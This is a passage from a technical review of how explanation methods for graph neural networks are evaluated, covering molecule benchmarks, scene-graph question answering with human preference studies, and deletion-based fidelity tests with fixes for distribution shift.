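| oscar, class 0 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The other 14 GNNs have enough layers for their keys, and all 15 have a test F1 of at least 0.919. CAM matched the keys best on 13 of the 15 benchmarks, all except charlie and golf. Its average rank was significantly better than that of every other explainer, while saliency, Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer were not significantly different from random scores. Papers that test on MUTAG and one or two other datasets have too few benchmarks for a significant ranking, since Fontanesi and colleagues calculate that at least seven are necessary. Their own significance levels are probably too optimistic, because several of their benchmarks share a source dataset and are not independent.

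Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also found that CAM did well, using different molecules, keys and architectures. This is the most consistent positive finding on molecules. However, CAM works only on GNNs that pool the node vectors in a particular way, and neither B-XAIC nor Chen and colleagues included it.

Saliency's results are harder to understand. On november its AUROC was 0.02, far below chance, so it ranked nearly every atom in the key below nearly every other atom. It evidently responds to the pattern but scores it low, which the paper doesn't explain. On B-XAIC, also with GIN, saliency was among the best methods at finding the right atoms. The two benchmarks therefore support opposite conclusions about saliency.

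### Setting the weights by hand

Matuszek and colleagues set the weights of the 14 GNNs in WOMBAT by hand instead of training them, so it is known what each one computes. Each GNN works like a logical circuit that detects one chemical pattern without rings. A message passes between two atoms only if both atoms and the bond are of the required kind. After the last layer, the GNN outputs "yes" if at least one atom has received all the necessary signals. In tests on millions of molecules from the public database PubChem, including many that contain only part of a pattern, the GNNs classified every molecule correctly.

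Here the reason for the prediction matches the reason for the label by design, but explainers can still fail. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were mostly no better than random. The other results depend on the model's final step, which has two versions that both classify the molecules correctly. One takes the maximum over all atoms, and the other uses a product whose output cannot exceed 1. Integrated Gradients did best and ranked the atoms perfectly in every positive molecule for 11 of the 14 patterns, but only with one of the two versions. Saliency did well with the maximum but poorly with the product, because the product's output is flat around the actual input, as in the one-variable example by Sundararajan and colleagues.

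Even Integrated Gradients sometimes marked an atom that had no effect on the output. In one molecule, it scored a carbon atom outside the pattern higher than some atoms in the pattern. The method uses artificial inputs between an empty molecule and the real one, and at some of these the carbon strengthened a signal near the decision threshold. Matuszek and colleagues used this finding to build a second GNN for another pattern. On real molecules, it makes the same predictions as the first GNN for that pattern, but it performs redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly on the first GNN but spread its scores over the surrounding atoms on the second.

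The pattern and the predictions were the same in both cases, but the accuracy of the explanations depended on how the GNN carried out the calculation. That cannot be determined from the GNN's accuracy or from an answer key. Because hand-built GNNs differ from trained ones, Matuszek and colleagues do not claim to know how common such failures are in practice, and they warn against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard.

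## Scene graphs judged by people and by the words of the question

Scene graphs have the same basic difficulty as molecules with laboratory labels, because nobody knows which objects a GNN relied on. But researchers can ask ordinary people which of two explanations is better, whereas judging an explanation of a molecule requires a chemist. Almost anyone can tell, for example, that a sheep on a meadow is a good reason to call a photograph a farm scene.

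### Visual Genome and GQA

Most scene graphs in this research come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that crowd workers described in their own words. Each node is an object with a name and a box marking its place in the picture. For GQA, a dataset for visual question answering, a program used these graphs to generate about 22.7 million questions, such as whether a picture contains apples or whether a cat is to the left or right of a flower.

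*GraphVQA* (Liang, Jiang and Liu, 2021) reports 85,638 scene graphs in GQA's training and validation sets, with an average of 16 objects and 51 relations each. Objects also have attributes such as "white" or "standing". The paper's GNN turns each question into a series of vectors, one per layer, and uses them to guide message passing. For a question about the red object to the left of the girl with the hamburger, information can pass from the hamburger to the girl and then to a red tray, which is the answer.

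This GNN answered 94.78 per cent of the questions correctly. A version that received only the questions reached 41.07 per cent, because many questions have few possible answers or one answer that is much likelier than the rest. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture.

### Recognising the type of scene

In 2019, Pope and colleagues tested explainers on the tasks of distinguishing country from urban scenes and indoor from outdoor ones. For each node, their GNN received 2,048 features that an image classifier had computed from the object's part of the photograph, but not the object's name. It treated all relations as the same kind of edge.

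They proposed three scores. Fidelity is the fall in accuracy after removing every object that the explainer scores above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it a version of Fidelity+. For the other two, let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the sets of objects marked as evidence for each class, and $V$ the set of all objects:

$$\text{contrastivity} = \frac{|m_0 \cup m_1| - |m_0 \cap m_1|}{|m_0 \cup m_1|}, \qquad \text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|m_0 \cup m_1|}{|V|}$$

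Suppose a picture has ten objects, and an explainer marks a cow, a barn and a road as evidence for "country" and the road and a bus as evidence for "urban". Three of the four marked objects are marked for only one class, so contrastivity is 75 per cent. The other six objects are unmarked, so sparsity is 60 per cent.

The first figure in each cell is for country and urban scenes, the second for indoor and outdoor ones:

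| Explainer | Fidelity | Contrastivity (%) | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.18 | 12 / 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 / 0.25 | 99.99 / 100 | 3 / 3 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over layers | 0.26 / 0.24 | 58 / 60 | 1 / 1 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.12 / 0.06 | 30 / 68 | 61 / 64 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.07 / 0.04 | 81 / 73 | 59 / 76 |

Excitation backpropagation passes the prediction back through only the network's positive weights, and its contrastive variant favours objects that are specific to one class. Pope and colleagues recommended Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size because it had the highest contrastivity and good fidelity. They considered the plain gradient unsuitable for explaining a particular class, despite its high fidelity.

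The fidelity scores are hard to compare because the explainers marked very different numbers of objects. The gradient method marked about 88 per cent of the objects in country and urban scenes, and removing that many would damage almost any prediction. The two versions of excitation backpropagation marked far fewer and had lower fidelity.

Grad-CAM's nearly perfect contrastivity may also be due more to the task than to the method. In a two-class network of this kind, each training step changes a feature's two class weights by equal and opposite amounts. An object that counts towards "country" therefore tends to count against "urban", and because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, it marks the object for only one class. The gradient method, by contrast, is likely to mark an object for both classes, because it marks any object for which enough of the 2,048 features have a positive gradient.

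### ReFine and RC-Explainer

Two later papers with the same first author used a harder task. *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used 4,443 scene graphs selected from Visual Genome in five classes: stadium, street, farm, surfing and forest. Its GNN classified 64 per cent of the test graphs correctly, so more than a third of the predictions being explained were wrong.

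The paper introduced ReFine. Its first stage learned patterns such as livestock for farms and people playing sport for stadiums, and its second stage adjusted the explanation to the individual picture.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, used the same selection of scene graphs and the same type of GNN to test RC-Explainer. This method builds an explanation one edge at a time. A small network chooses each edge and learns from a reward. Let $p$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full graph, $p_{k-1}$ its probability on the edges chosen so far, and $p_k$ its probability after adding edge $k$. The reward is

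$$R_k = p \log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} \pm 1$$

with $+1$ if the chosen edges now lead to the same prediction as the full graph, and $-1$ otherwise. If $p$ is 0.9 and the new edge raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, enough to restore the prediction, the reward is $0.9 \times \log 2 + 1 = 1.62$. An edge that repeats what the others already contribute earns almost nothing beyond the fixed term.

Both papers measured how often the explanation alone led to the same prediction as the full graph, which is 1 minus the model-focused Fidelity-. They combined the results for ten sizes of explanation, from 10 to 100 per cent of the edges, into one score. The 2021 paper also tested the explainers on BA-3motif, whose artificial graphs contain a planted house, ring or grid, so its results can be compared directly:

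| Explainer | Scene graphs, 2021 | Scene graphs, 2022 | Planted motifs, same score | Planted motifs, recall of top 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.518 | 0.243 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.917 | – | – |
| GNNExplainer | 0.895 | 0.802 | 0.528 | 0.157 |
| PGExplainer | 0.790 | 0.757 | 0.586 | 0.293 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.792 | 0.754 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| CXPlain | – | 0.775 | – | – |
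| ReFine | 0.914 | – | 0.630 | 0.304 |
| RC-Explainer | – | 0.901 | – | – |

In the 2021 results, GNNExplainer was the best of the four older methods on scene graphs and the worst at recovering planted motifs. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.4 for those four methods, but rises to 0.3 if ReFine is included, because ReFine came first in both. Part of the difference between the rankings arises because the two datasets were scored differently; with the same score on both, the correlation for the four older methods is 0.2. These results fit the reversal in *GraphFramEx*, but four or five methods are too few to confirm it. All the recall figures are low partly because five edges cannot cover a six-edge house or a twelve-edge grid.

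The two columns for scene graphs are more troubling. Saliency ranked last of the four older methods in 2021 and first in 2022, while GNNExplainer fell from first to second. The team, the score and the type of GNN were the same, and the GNNs were about equally accurate. The papers do not explain the change. Different explainer settings or a newly trained GNN could be responsible, so a ranking from one such experiment may change when the experiment is repeated. *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching*, a 2023 paper on another explainer, repeats ReFine's 0.914 on scene graphs but reports only 0.576 for ReFine on the planted motifs, below PGExplainer's 0.586 in the original comparison.

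RC-Explainer's advantage was also smaller on scene graphs than elsewhere. With 10 per cent of the edges, its explanations preserved 98.6 per cent of predictions on mutagenic molecules, compared with 86.8 per cent for the next best method. On networks of Reddit discussions, it led by 47.2 to 30.0 per cent. On scene graphs, it preserved 97.6 per cent at this size and Grad-CAM 89.4 per cent, but over all sizes Grad-CAM scored slightly higher. This is a good result for Grad-CAM, which needs no training, whereas RC-Explainer is trained with a reward that directly favours explanations that preserve the prediction.

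Wang and colleagues suggest that the appearance of the objects may be more informative than the relations between them. A picture of a road, for example, might be enough to identify a street. The data support this, since the graphs average 35 objects but only 18 relations, or about one neighbour per object. ReFine's results also support it. Its second stage accounted for 32 per cent of its improvement over PGExplainer on planted motifs but only 6 per cent on scene graphs, and the 2021 paper also suggests that informative node features are the reason.

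Adding edges sometimes made RC-Explainer's explanations worse. In one picture, it first chose the edge "surfboard on water", which almost restored the prediction "surfing", and then "footprint on sand", which did not help. The paper attributes such failures partly to distribution shift, because two unconnected pairs of objects look unlike any complete scene graph.

The 2022 paper also measured contrastivity, but defined it as the absolute rank correlation between an explainer's edge scores for different classes, where lower is better. Grad-CAM, which had almost perfect contrastivity in 2019, was second worst of seven methods, at 0.43. The two definitions can conflict, because opposite explanations are ideal under the 2019 definition but can get the worst possible score under the 2022 one. If an explainer exactly reverses its ranking from one class to another, the correlation is −1, and its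 absolute value is 1.

Another test compared each explainer's scores on the trained GNN with its scores on an untrained copy. On scene graphs, the correlation between the two was 0.83 for PGExplainer, 0.38 for Grad-CAM and 0.31 for RC-Explainer. PGExplainer's explanations therefore depended little on what the GNN had learned.

No one outside the team judged the explanations in either paper. In a street scene, RC-Explainer selected a car on a road and a van in a street, while other methods marked trees and people. Wang and colleagues regarded the trees and people as spurious because they often appear in street scenes but don't define such scenes, though the GNN may have relied on them.

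### A GNN that answers from a few objects

Tilli and Vu (2024), in *Intrinsic Subgraph Generation for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, asked people to judge explanations. They first built a self-explainable GNN for GQA, based on the design by Liang and colleagues. The GNN selects a few objects and answers the question from them.

The GNN has four layers. In the last one, it compares the vector $x_i$ of each object with a vector $q$ that represents part of the question, and gives the object the score

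$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{x_i \cdot q}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the objects with the highest scores, discards the rest, and computes the answer from the question and the remaining vectors. The selected objects are the explanation.

With 15 per cent of the objects, or two or three in an average graph, the GNN answered 94.79 per cent of the validation questions correctly. This is about the same as the GNN by Liang and colleagues, which uses all objects and answered 94.78 per cent correctly. Accuracy was no higher with 20 to 50 per cent of the objects (93.20 to 94.72 per cent), and it fell to 77.88 per cent with 10 per cent of them.

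The answer can depend on more than the two or three selected objects, because the first three layers pass messages through the whole graph before the selection takes place. In a graph with 16 objects and about 50 relations, three steps often reach most of the picture. For example, the vector of a selected girl may contain information about the hamburger in her hand, even if the GNN then discards the hamburger. The explanation shows which objects the GNN collected information from after the selection, but it may omit the objects where that information originated.

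### What people preferred

According to Tilli and Vu, GQA has no ground-truth explanations, so they compared their model's subgraphs with those of GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and a random explainer. The objects that the program used to generate each question could in principle serve as ground truth, like the atoms in rule-based molecule tasks, but they would again explain the label and not the GNN's prediction.

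Sixteen participants each made 18 comparisons, for a total of 288. For each comparison, they saw the photograph, the question, the GNN's answer, the correct answer and two copies of the scene graph with different objects highlighted. They chose the better explanation or rated the two equally good or equally bad, and either of these ratings counted as a tie. Most participants knew little or nothing about explainable AI.

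Tilli and Vu analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each method $i$ a score $p_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ is preferred to } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The GNN's own subgraphs scored 0.52, GNNExplainer 0.35, Integrated Gradients 0.09 and random explanations 0.04. These scores imply that people would prefer the GNN's own subgraph to GNNExplainer's in about 60 per cent of comparisons, and GNNExplainer's to Integrated Gradients' in about 80 per cent.

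The study compared each pair of methods only 48 times. If people had no preference, chance would typically move the result about 7 percentage points from 50%. The preference for GNNExplainer over Integrated Gradients is much too large to be due to chance, but the lead of the GNN's own subgraphs over GNNExplainer could be. That lead also varied with the type of question. People preferred GNNExplainer for questions about attributes and relations, and the GNN's own subgraphs for questions about whether an object was present. For questions about an object's category, the scores were 0.99 and 0, probably because there were very few comparisons.

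The design may have favoured the methods with compact explanations. GNNExplainer and the GNN's own selection could mark only 15 per cent of the objects, while Integrated Gradients and the random explainer had no such limit. The instructions mentioned that some methods marked more objects than others. Participants also did not see the names of the relations. To judge an explanation of whether a woman was to the left or right of a phone, they had to work out the decisive relation from the photograph, which the GNN never received.

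### Scoring explanations by their words

Human studies are slow and expensive, so Tilli and Vu looked for automatic scores that would predict people's preferences. They reasoned that a good explanation should include the objects named in the question and, if the answer is an object, the answer too.

Let $S_i$ be the set of object names in explanation $i$, $a_i$ the correct answer, and $Q_i$ the words of the question that can match an object. Over $n$ explanations, the two scores are

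$$\text{answer-word score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(a_i \in S_i), \qquad \text{question-word score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|Q_i \cap S_i|}{|Q_i|}$$

One GQA question is whether the girl to the right of the person wears shorts. An explanation consisting of the girl, the shorts and a tree includes two of the three objects in the question, so its question-word score is 0.67. The answer is "yes", which cannot match an object, so the question does not count towards the answer-word score.

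A third score measures accuracy after replacing the vectors of the marked objects, and of any relations between them, with random numbers. The graph keeps its shape. The lower the accuracy, the more important the marked objects should be. Tilli and Vu calculated all three scores on a random tenth of the validation data:

| Explanation | Answer word found (%) | Question words found (%) | Accuracy after removal (%) | Human preference |
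|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN's own subgraph | 75.15 | 78.35 | 37.13 | 0.52 |
| GNNExplainer | 89.12 | 59.67 | 33.28 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.14 | 39.95 | 33.28 | 0.09 |
| Random | 30.59 | 29.79 | 52.10 | 0.04 |
| PGM-Explainer | 22.37 | 24.67 | 69.46 | not tested |

Ranking the four methods in the human study by the question-word score gave the same order as people's judgments, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 for the answer-word score and −0.48 for accuracy after removal, where a negative value is expected. Tilli and Vu concluded that the scores are effective automatic measures of an explanation's quality.

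This conclusion is based on four data points, since the published correlations can be reproduced from the four rows that have a human preference score. A score that ranked four methods at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human order, and the study tried three scores.

Even a reliable correlation would only show that the question-word score measures plausibility. Participants looked for objects that seemed relevant to the question, and the score measures nearly the same thing. Neither requires knowledge of how the GNN reached its answer. A program that marked every object named in the question would get a perfect question-word score without using the GNN, just as PageRank does well on planted motifs. If it also marked the object named in the correct answer, its answer-word score would be perfect too. The study did not include such a baseline, and people might well have preferred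 it to every explainer.

Word scores are also a poor fit for questions about missing objects. When asked whether a picture contained pizza trays or hand soaps, the GNN correctly answered "no" because neither appears in the graph. There is therefore no particular object to mark.

### Why people and the removal test disagree

In the removal test, accuracy fell from 94.79 to 33.28 per cent whether the objects removed were those selected by Integrated Gradients or by GNNExplainer. The two methods therefore found equally important objects by this measure, yet people strongly preferred GNNExplainer. One interpretation is that Integrated Gradients' explanations were faithful to the model but implausible to people.

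The detailed results make that interpretation doubtful. Tilli and Vu repeated the removal test on GNNs that kept different shares of the objects:

| Objects kept by the GNN | Own subgraph | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | Random | PGM-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 37.13 | 33.28 | 33.28 | 52.10 | 69.46 |
| 20% | 45.63 | 30.87 | 30.87 | 51.07 | 70.29 |
| 25% | 37.13 | 33.28 | 33.28 | 52.10 | 69.46 |
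| 30% | 39.88 | 34.82 | 34.82 | 48.58 | 61.74 |
| 50% | 35.37 | 33.15 | 33.15 | 48.49 | 58.48 |

GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients have identical results in every row, although the selections of one included the answer word in 89 per cent of cases and those of the other in 8 per cent. Selections this different are very unlikely to produce the same accuracy to two decimal places on about 13,000 questions, let alone for five GNNs. The rows for the 15 and 25 per cent GNNs are also identical, although these GNNs differ in their accuracy on the full graphs and in their word scores.

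The paper does not comment on these coincidences. A copying error could explain the repeated row. The columns might match because both methods give graded scores. If the test randomised every object with a nonzero score, it would have erased nearly the whole graph for both methods, leaving the GNN with little but the question. Its accuracy of 31 to 35 per cent fits this, as it is below the 41 per cent that Liang and colleagues achieved with a model trained on questions alone. Whatever the cause, the equal figures are not good evidence that the two methods found equally important objects.

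The explanations also differ in size, which further complicates the comparison. Integrated Gradients was allowed to mark more than 15 per cent of the objects, and removing more objects generally does more damage. But if it had marked most of the graph, it should have included the answer word much more often than the random explainer, and it included the word much less often. The objects counted in the word scores may therefore not be the ones that the removal test erased.

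Removing the objects that PGM-Explainer selected left accuracy at 69.46 per cent, compared with 52.10 per cent for random objects, so its objects seem to matter less than random ones. This comparison is unfair because PGM-Explainer could mark only 15 per cent of the objects, while the random explainer had no size limit. The random explainer included the answer word about 30 per cent of the time whatever share the GNN kept, which suggests that it always marked nearly 30 per cent of the objects. But PGM-Explainer also did worse when it could mark 30 per cent, with accuracy at 61.74 per cent compared with 48.58 per cent, and even when it could mark 50 per cent. Tilli and Vu left it out of the human study because GNNExplainer had done better and also works by altering the input, so it is unknown whether people would have noticed the problem.

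Low accuracy after removing the marked objects supports an explanation, but Tilli and Vu point out that high accuracy can mean either that the objects are unimportant or that the GNN is exploiting biases that let it answer without them. People cannot tell which is true by looking at the graph. If a GNN based its answer on the question's wording, a faithful explanation might mark no relevant object, and participants would probably reject it.

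### A larger study with explanations of equal size

In *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (December 2024), Tilli and Vu corrected some of these weaknesses. Sixty participants made 1,080 comparisons, always between explanations with the same number of objects. The study compared different ways of training the self-explainable GNN but left out post-hoc explainers.

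Training such a GNN is difficult because selecting objects is an all-or-nothing step. A small change in an object's score usually leaves the selection as it was, so the gradient is zero and gives no indication of how to improve. The method from the first study, IMLE, estimates a gradient by comparing two selections. Let $\theta$ be the current scores, $z(\theta)$ the selection they produce, written as ones and zeros, and $L$ the error in the answer. Leaving out the random noise that the method adds to both sets of scores, the estimate is

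$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\big[z(\theta) - z(\theta')\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \lambda \nabla_z L$$

The adjusted scores $\theta'$ favour objects that would reduce the error. If an object is in the first selection but not the second, its estimated gradient is positive and training lowers its score. The result depends on the step size $\lambda$, which has to be set by hand. AIMLE adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, and SIMPLE instead calculates how likely each object is to be among the $k$ selected. Tilli and Vu excluded a fourth method because it answered only 31 per cent of the questions correctly.

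The first three columns are averages over training runs with different settings, and the next three show how often participants preferred each method:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Answer word found (%) | Question words found (%) | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMLE | 93.34 | 92.66 | 80.86 | 226 | 339 | 155 | 0.17 |
| SIMPLE | 91.05 | 84.47 | 73.56 | 200 | 257 | 263 | −0.07 |
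| IMLE | 81.13 | 65.15 | 72.88 | 181 | 350 | 189 | −0.10 |

The published human preference scores put the methods in the same order as both word scores. Tilli and Vu report rank correlations of 1 and conclude that the word scores also work for comparing self-explainable GNNs. But with only three methods, a random ranking would match that order one time in six.

The raw counts do not clearly support the published order either. SIMPLE had 63 more losses than wins, and IMLE had 8 more losses than wins. Tilli and Vu gave ties a weight of one sixth because 44 per cent of the comparisons were ties. If each tie counts as half a win, as in the first study, AIMLE has 395.5 points, IMLE 356 and SIMPLE 328.5. Each pair of methods was compared equally often, so the standard Bradley–Terry model would rank them in that order. The rank correlation with both word scores would then be 0.5 instead of 1.

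The correlations also combine data from different models. The word scores are averaged over every number of objects and every batch size (the number of examples in each training step), and these averages differ widely between methods. Yet Tilli and Vu attribute the many ties to similar word scores across methods, which suggests that participants saw explanations from a smaller and more even set of models.

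The individual training runs are better evidence of what the word scores measure. With five selected objects, two GNNs trained with SIMPLE answered 91.57 and 91.53 per cent of the questions correctly. The first included the answer word in 60 per cent of its explanations and the second in 98 per cent. The only reported difference in their settings was the batch size. Similarly, in the first study, the GNN that kept 20 per cent of the objects included the answer word in only 34 per cent of its explanations but was about as accurate as the others.

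In both GNNs, the selected objects are the ones whose vectors produce the answer, so a lower word score does not make the explanation less faithful. The lower score probably means that the GNN moved the necessary information to other objects in earlier layers. Using word scores to choose between the two GNNs would favor the one whose internal workings look more natural, which may be a sensible preference but does not test an explainer.

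### Work since 2025

More recent studies have not repeated these human comparisons on a larger range of explainers. *i-WiViG* (2025) compares its explanations of photographs with GNNExplainer's by eye. Its graphs connect windows of an image instead of named objects. For a volleyball court, its explanation links the players on both sides of the net, while GNNExplainer's covers more of the picture and concentrates on the floor. A GNN may use the floor to recognise an indoor court, even though the explanation that links the players sounds better.

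*Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (2025) applies saliency, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling to a GNN that determines a location from scene graphs. It also considers attention weights, and cites earlier advice to treat them as explanations only after checking that changes in attention accompany changes in performance.

Künzel, Munz-Körner, Tilli, Vu and colleagues (2025) give people a more practical task in *Visual explainable artificial intelligence for graph-based visual question answering*. Their visual tool helps users find wrong answers and correct mistakes in the scene graph. Researchers can check success against the photograph, so it does not depend on which explanation a user prefers.

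Driving scenes come closest to having human-labeled ground truth for explanations. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses 2,465 graphs in which annotators marked at least one object as relevant, and trains a GNN to predict these labels. Researchers could also use the labels to score explanations of a separate driving model, but the scores would measure only plausibility.

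## Deletion tests on graphs without an answer key

A deletion test needs only a trained GNN and an explanation. The evaluator removes the edges marked by the explanation, or keeps only those edges, and records how the prediction changes. Fidelity+ and Fidelity- have become the usual scores for real graphs because this test works on payment networks, web pages and molecules without needing chemists, volunteers or planted motifs to provide an answer key. These scores can replace an answer key only if they rank explainers as a correct key would, and if the GNN's output on an altered graph indicates how it treats the intact one.

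### Agreement with a key where there is one

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022), which uses two measures from causal inference. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of graphs whose predicted label changes when the evaluator removes the explanation, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share whose predicted label stays the same when the GNN receives only the explanation. PN equals the model-focused Fidelity+, and PS equals 1 minus the model-focused Fidelity-. Their harmonic mean, $F_{NS}$, is therefore the characterization score with equal weights.

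The paper also introduces an explainer, CF², which looks for a small mask that is both necessary and sufficient. Tan and colleagues compared it with GNNExplainer, CF-GNNExplainer and Gem, which trains a network to generate explanations. Three of their datasets had a key: BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a subset of the Mutagenicity molecules, where the key is a benzene ring with its NO₂ group. The first figure in each cell is the F1 score against the key, and the second is $F_{NS}$, both in per cent:

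| Explainer | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Mutagenicity subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 66.6 / 72.1 | 75.7 / 90.1 | 72.6 / 98.7 |
| Gem | 64.2 / 56.5 | 57.2 / 46.0 | 54.7 / 79.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 60.1 / 55.9 | 68.1 / 74.8 | 68.9 / 82.7 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 56.8 / 53.2 | 59.1 / 48.4 | 47.4 / 13.9 |

The two scores put the explainers in the same order on every dataset, so the rank correlations (Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ) are all 1.00. When the share of correctly classified edges replaces F1, both correlations remain 1.00 on Tree-Cycles, but τ falls to 0.66 and ρ to 0.79 on the other two datasets. With four explainers, a τ of about 0.66 means that the two scores rank one of the six pairs differently.

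A random order of four explainers would match the key's order one time in 24, so three matches are unlikely to be luck. Gem's place in the key's order also changes from second to fourth to third, and $F_{NS}$ ranks it the same each time, which is further support for the score. But the evidence consists of only four explainers on three datasets. CF² has an advantage on $F_{NS}$ by design, because its objective rewards explanations that pass these two tests. Size probably accounts for some of the agreement too. On the molecules, CF-GNNExplainer's explanations averaged 7.7 edges, about half as many as the others', while nitrobenzene alone has nine bonds. Small explanations miss part of the key and are also less likely to preserve the prediction.

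The conditions were also favourable. To build the molecule subset, Tan and colleagues kept the 448 mutagens that contain the key group and the 1,853 harmless molecules that lack it. Much like OpenGraphXAI, they dropped the other 2,036 molecules, all of which contradict the rule. Their GNNs then classified about 98 per cent of the graphs correctly on all three datasets. On NCI1 (compounds tested against lung cancer cells) and CiteSeer, which have no answer key, accuracy was 69 and 71 per cent. People need a deletion score for graphs like these, where nobody can check the correlation.

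An explainer can get a perfect PN score even when many of the edges it selects are wrong. On Tree-Cycles, PN was 100 per cent for all four explainers, although only 57 per cent of the edges that Gem selected belonged to the ring. Perhaps every explanation broke the ring somewhere, or perhaps the GNN's prediction changes whenever anything near the node is missing.

### Distribution shift

Suppose a GNN predicts that nitrobenzene is mutagenic, and a deletion test cuts the bond between the nitrogen and one of its oxygens. The graph now contains an unattached oxygen atom, so it no longer represents a possible molecule. The training data contained no such graphs, so the GNN's output could be almost anything. If its confidence falls, the bond may have mattered to the prediction, or the stray atom may have caused the fall. This difference between the training graphs and the altered ones is called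 distribution shift.

Keeping only the explanation usually changes the graph even more. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, note that an NO₂ group contributes two bonds, whereas a whole molecule in this dataset has about 30. Amara and colleagues found that the vectors a trained GNN computes for such fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to those of harmless molecules than to those of toxic ones, and the GNN classified the fragments as harmless. An explainer that had found the right group would therefore score worse on Fidelity-.

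Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, give an example with a planted motif. Their GNN correctly classified a graph that contained a house. Given the house alone, the GNN assigned the class "house" a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.70 for a different subgraph that contained less of the relevant evidence.

Zheng and colleagues also construct a case where the failure is certain. A random graph has $n$ nodes, and any two of them are connected with probability $p$. A classifier outputs "yes" if the graph contains a ring through all $n$ nodes and has at least $n^2p/4$ edges. Nearly every large random graph meets both conditions. The ring is the correct explanation for a "yes". But the ring has only $n$ edges, fewer than the threshold once $n$ exceeds $4/p$, so the classifier outputs "no" when given the ring alone, and the correct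 explanation gets the worst possible Fidelity-.

Bad explanations can also score well on deletion tests, because removing a large, irrelevant part of the graph may change the prediction and so raise Fidelity+. Researchers have proposed four fixes, which change either the graphs given to the GNN or the GNN itself.

### Completing the explanation with a generator

Wu and colleagues leave the GNN alone and rebuild a plausible graph around the explanation. In causal terms, they treat distribution shift as a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the subgraph and the prediction. Nobody can measure it directly, so they use a technique called front-door adjustment, which estimates an effect by way of an intermediate variable. Here that variable is a completed graph $G^*$ that contains the explanation $G_s$ and resembles the training data:

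$$P\big(Y \mid do(G_s)\big) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid G_s) \sum_{G'} P(Y \mid G^*, G')\,P(G')$$

The left side is the probability of prediction $Y$ when the evaluator sets the explanation to $G_s$, and $G'$ runs over the possible explanations. To compute this, Wu and colleagues train a generative model on the dataset, together with a second network that learns to tell generated graphs from real ones. They then sample completions of each explanation and feed them to the original GNN. The score is the average probability the GNN gives to the class in question.

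They tested six explainers on three datasets. TR3 contains 3,000 artificial graphs, each a random tree joined to one of three motifs. MNIST superpixels contains 70,000 handwritten digits, each turned into a graph of 75 image patches. In Graph-SST2, the nodes are words from film reviews, and the GNN predicts whether the review is positive. For the first two datasets, the reference ranking comes from each explainer's precision against a key. For the reviews it comes from 70 volunteers, who each chose the best explanation in ten questions. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking and the reference:

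| Dataset | Explanation alone | Completed graphs |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| MNIST superpixels | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

On TR3, the ordinary test failed because the GNN classified many isolated subgraphs as rings regardless of their contents. On the reviews, the ordinary test had little wrong with it, and the improvement is too small to mean much with six explainers.

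The rankings on the digits are less convincing than they look because, with completed graphs, all six explainers scored between 10.8 and 12.3 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that guessing among ten digits would give. Completing the graphs also restored only part of the right class's probability. On TR3, that probability was 0.96 for full graphs, 0.44 for the motif alone and 0.60 for completed graphs, so the generator recovered about a third of the loss. On the digits, it recovered a quarter. For single explanations, the correlation between score and precision stayed weak, rising from −0.11 to 0.17 with GNNExplainer on the digits.

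This repair does test the original GNN, and its main drawback is the need to train a good generator for every dataset. It assumes that the completions add nothing decisive, which is doubtful. The encoder in the published model reads the full graph as well as the explanation, and is trained partly to make graphs of the same class similar. A completed graph may therefore contain evidence for the class that the explanation lacked. The generator also can add edges only between nodes already in the explanation, so it cannot restore a missing atom or word.

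### Retraining after each deletion

Amara and colleagues change the GNN instead. GInX-Eval, their test with further training on reduced graphs, adapts a method for image classifiers called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator starts by deleting the top 10 per cent of an explainer's ranked edges from all training and test graphs, and repeats the test with 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on. If $t$ is the share of edges deleted,

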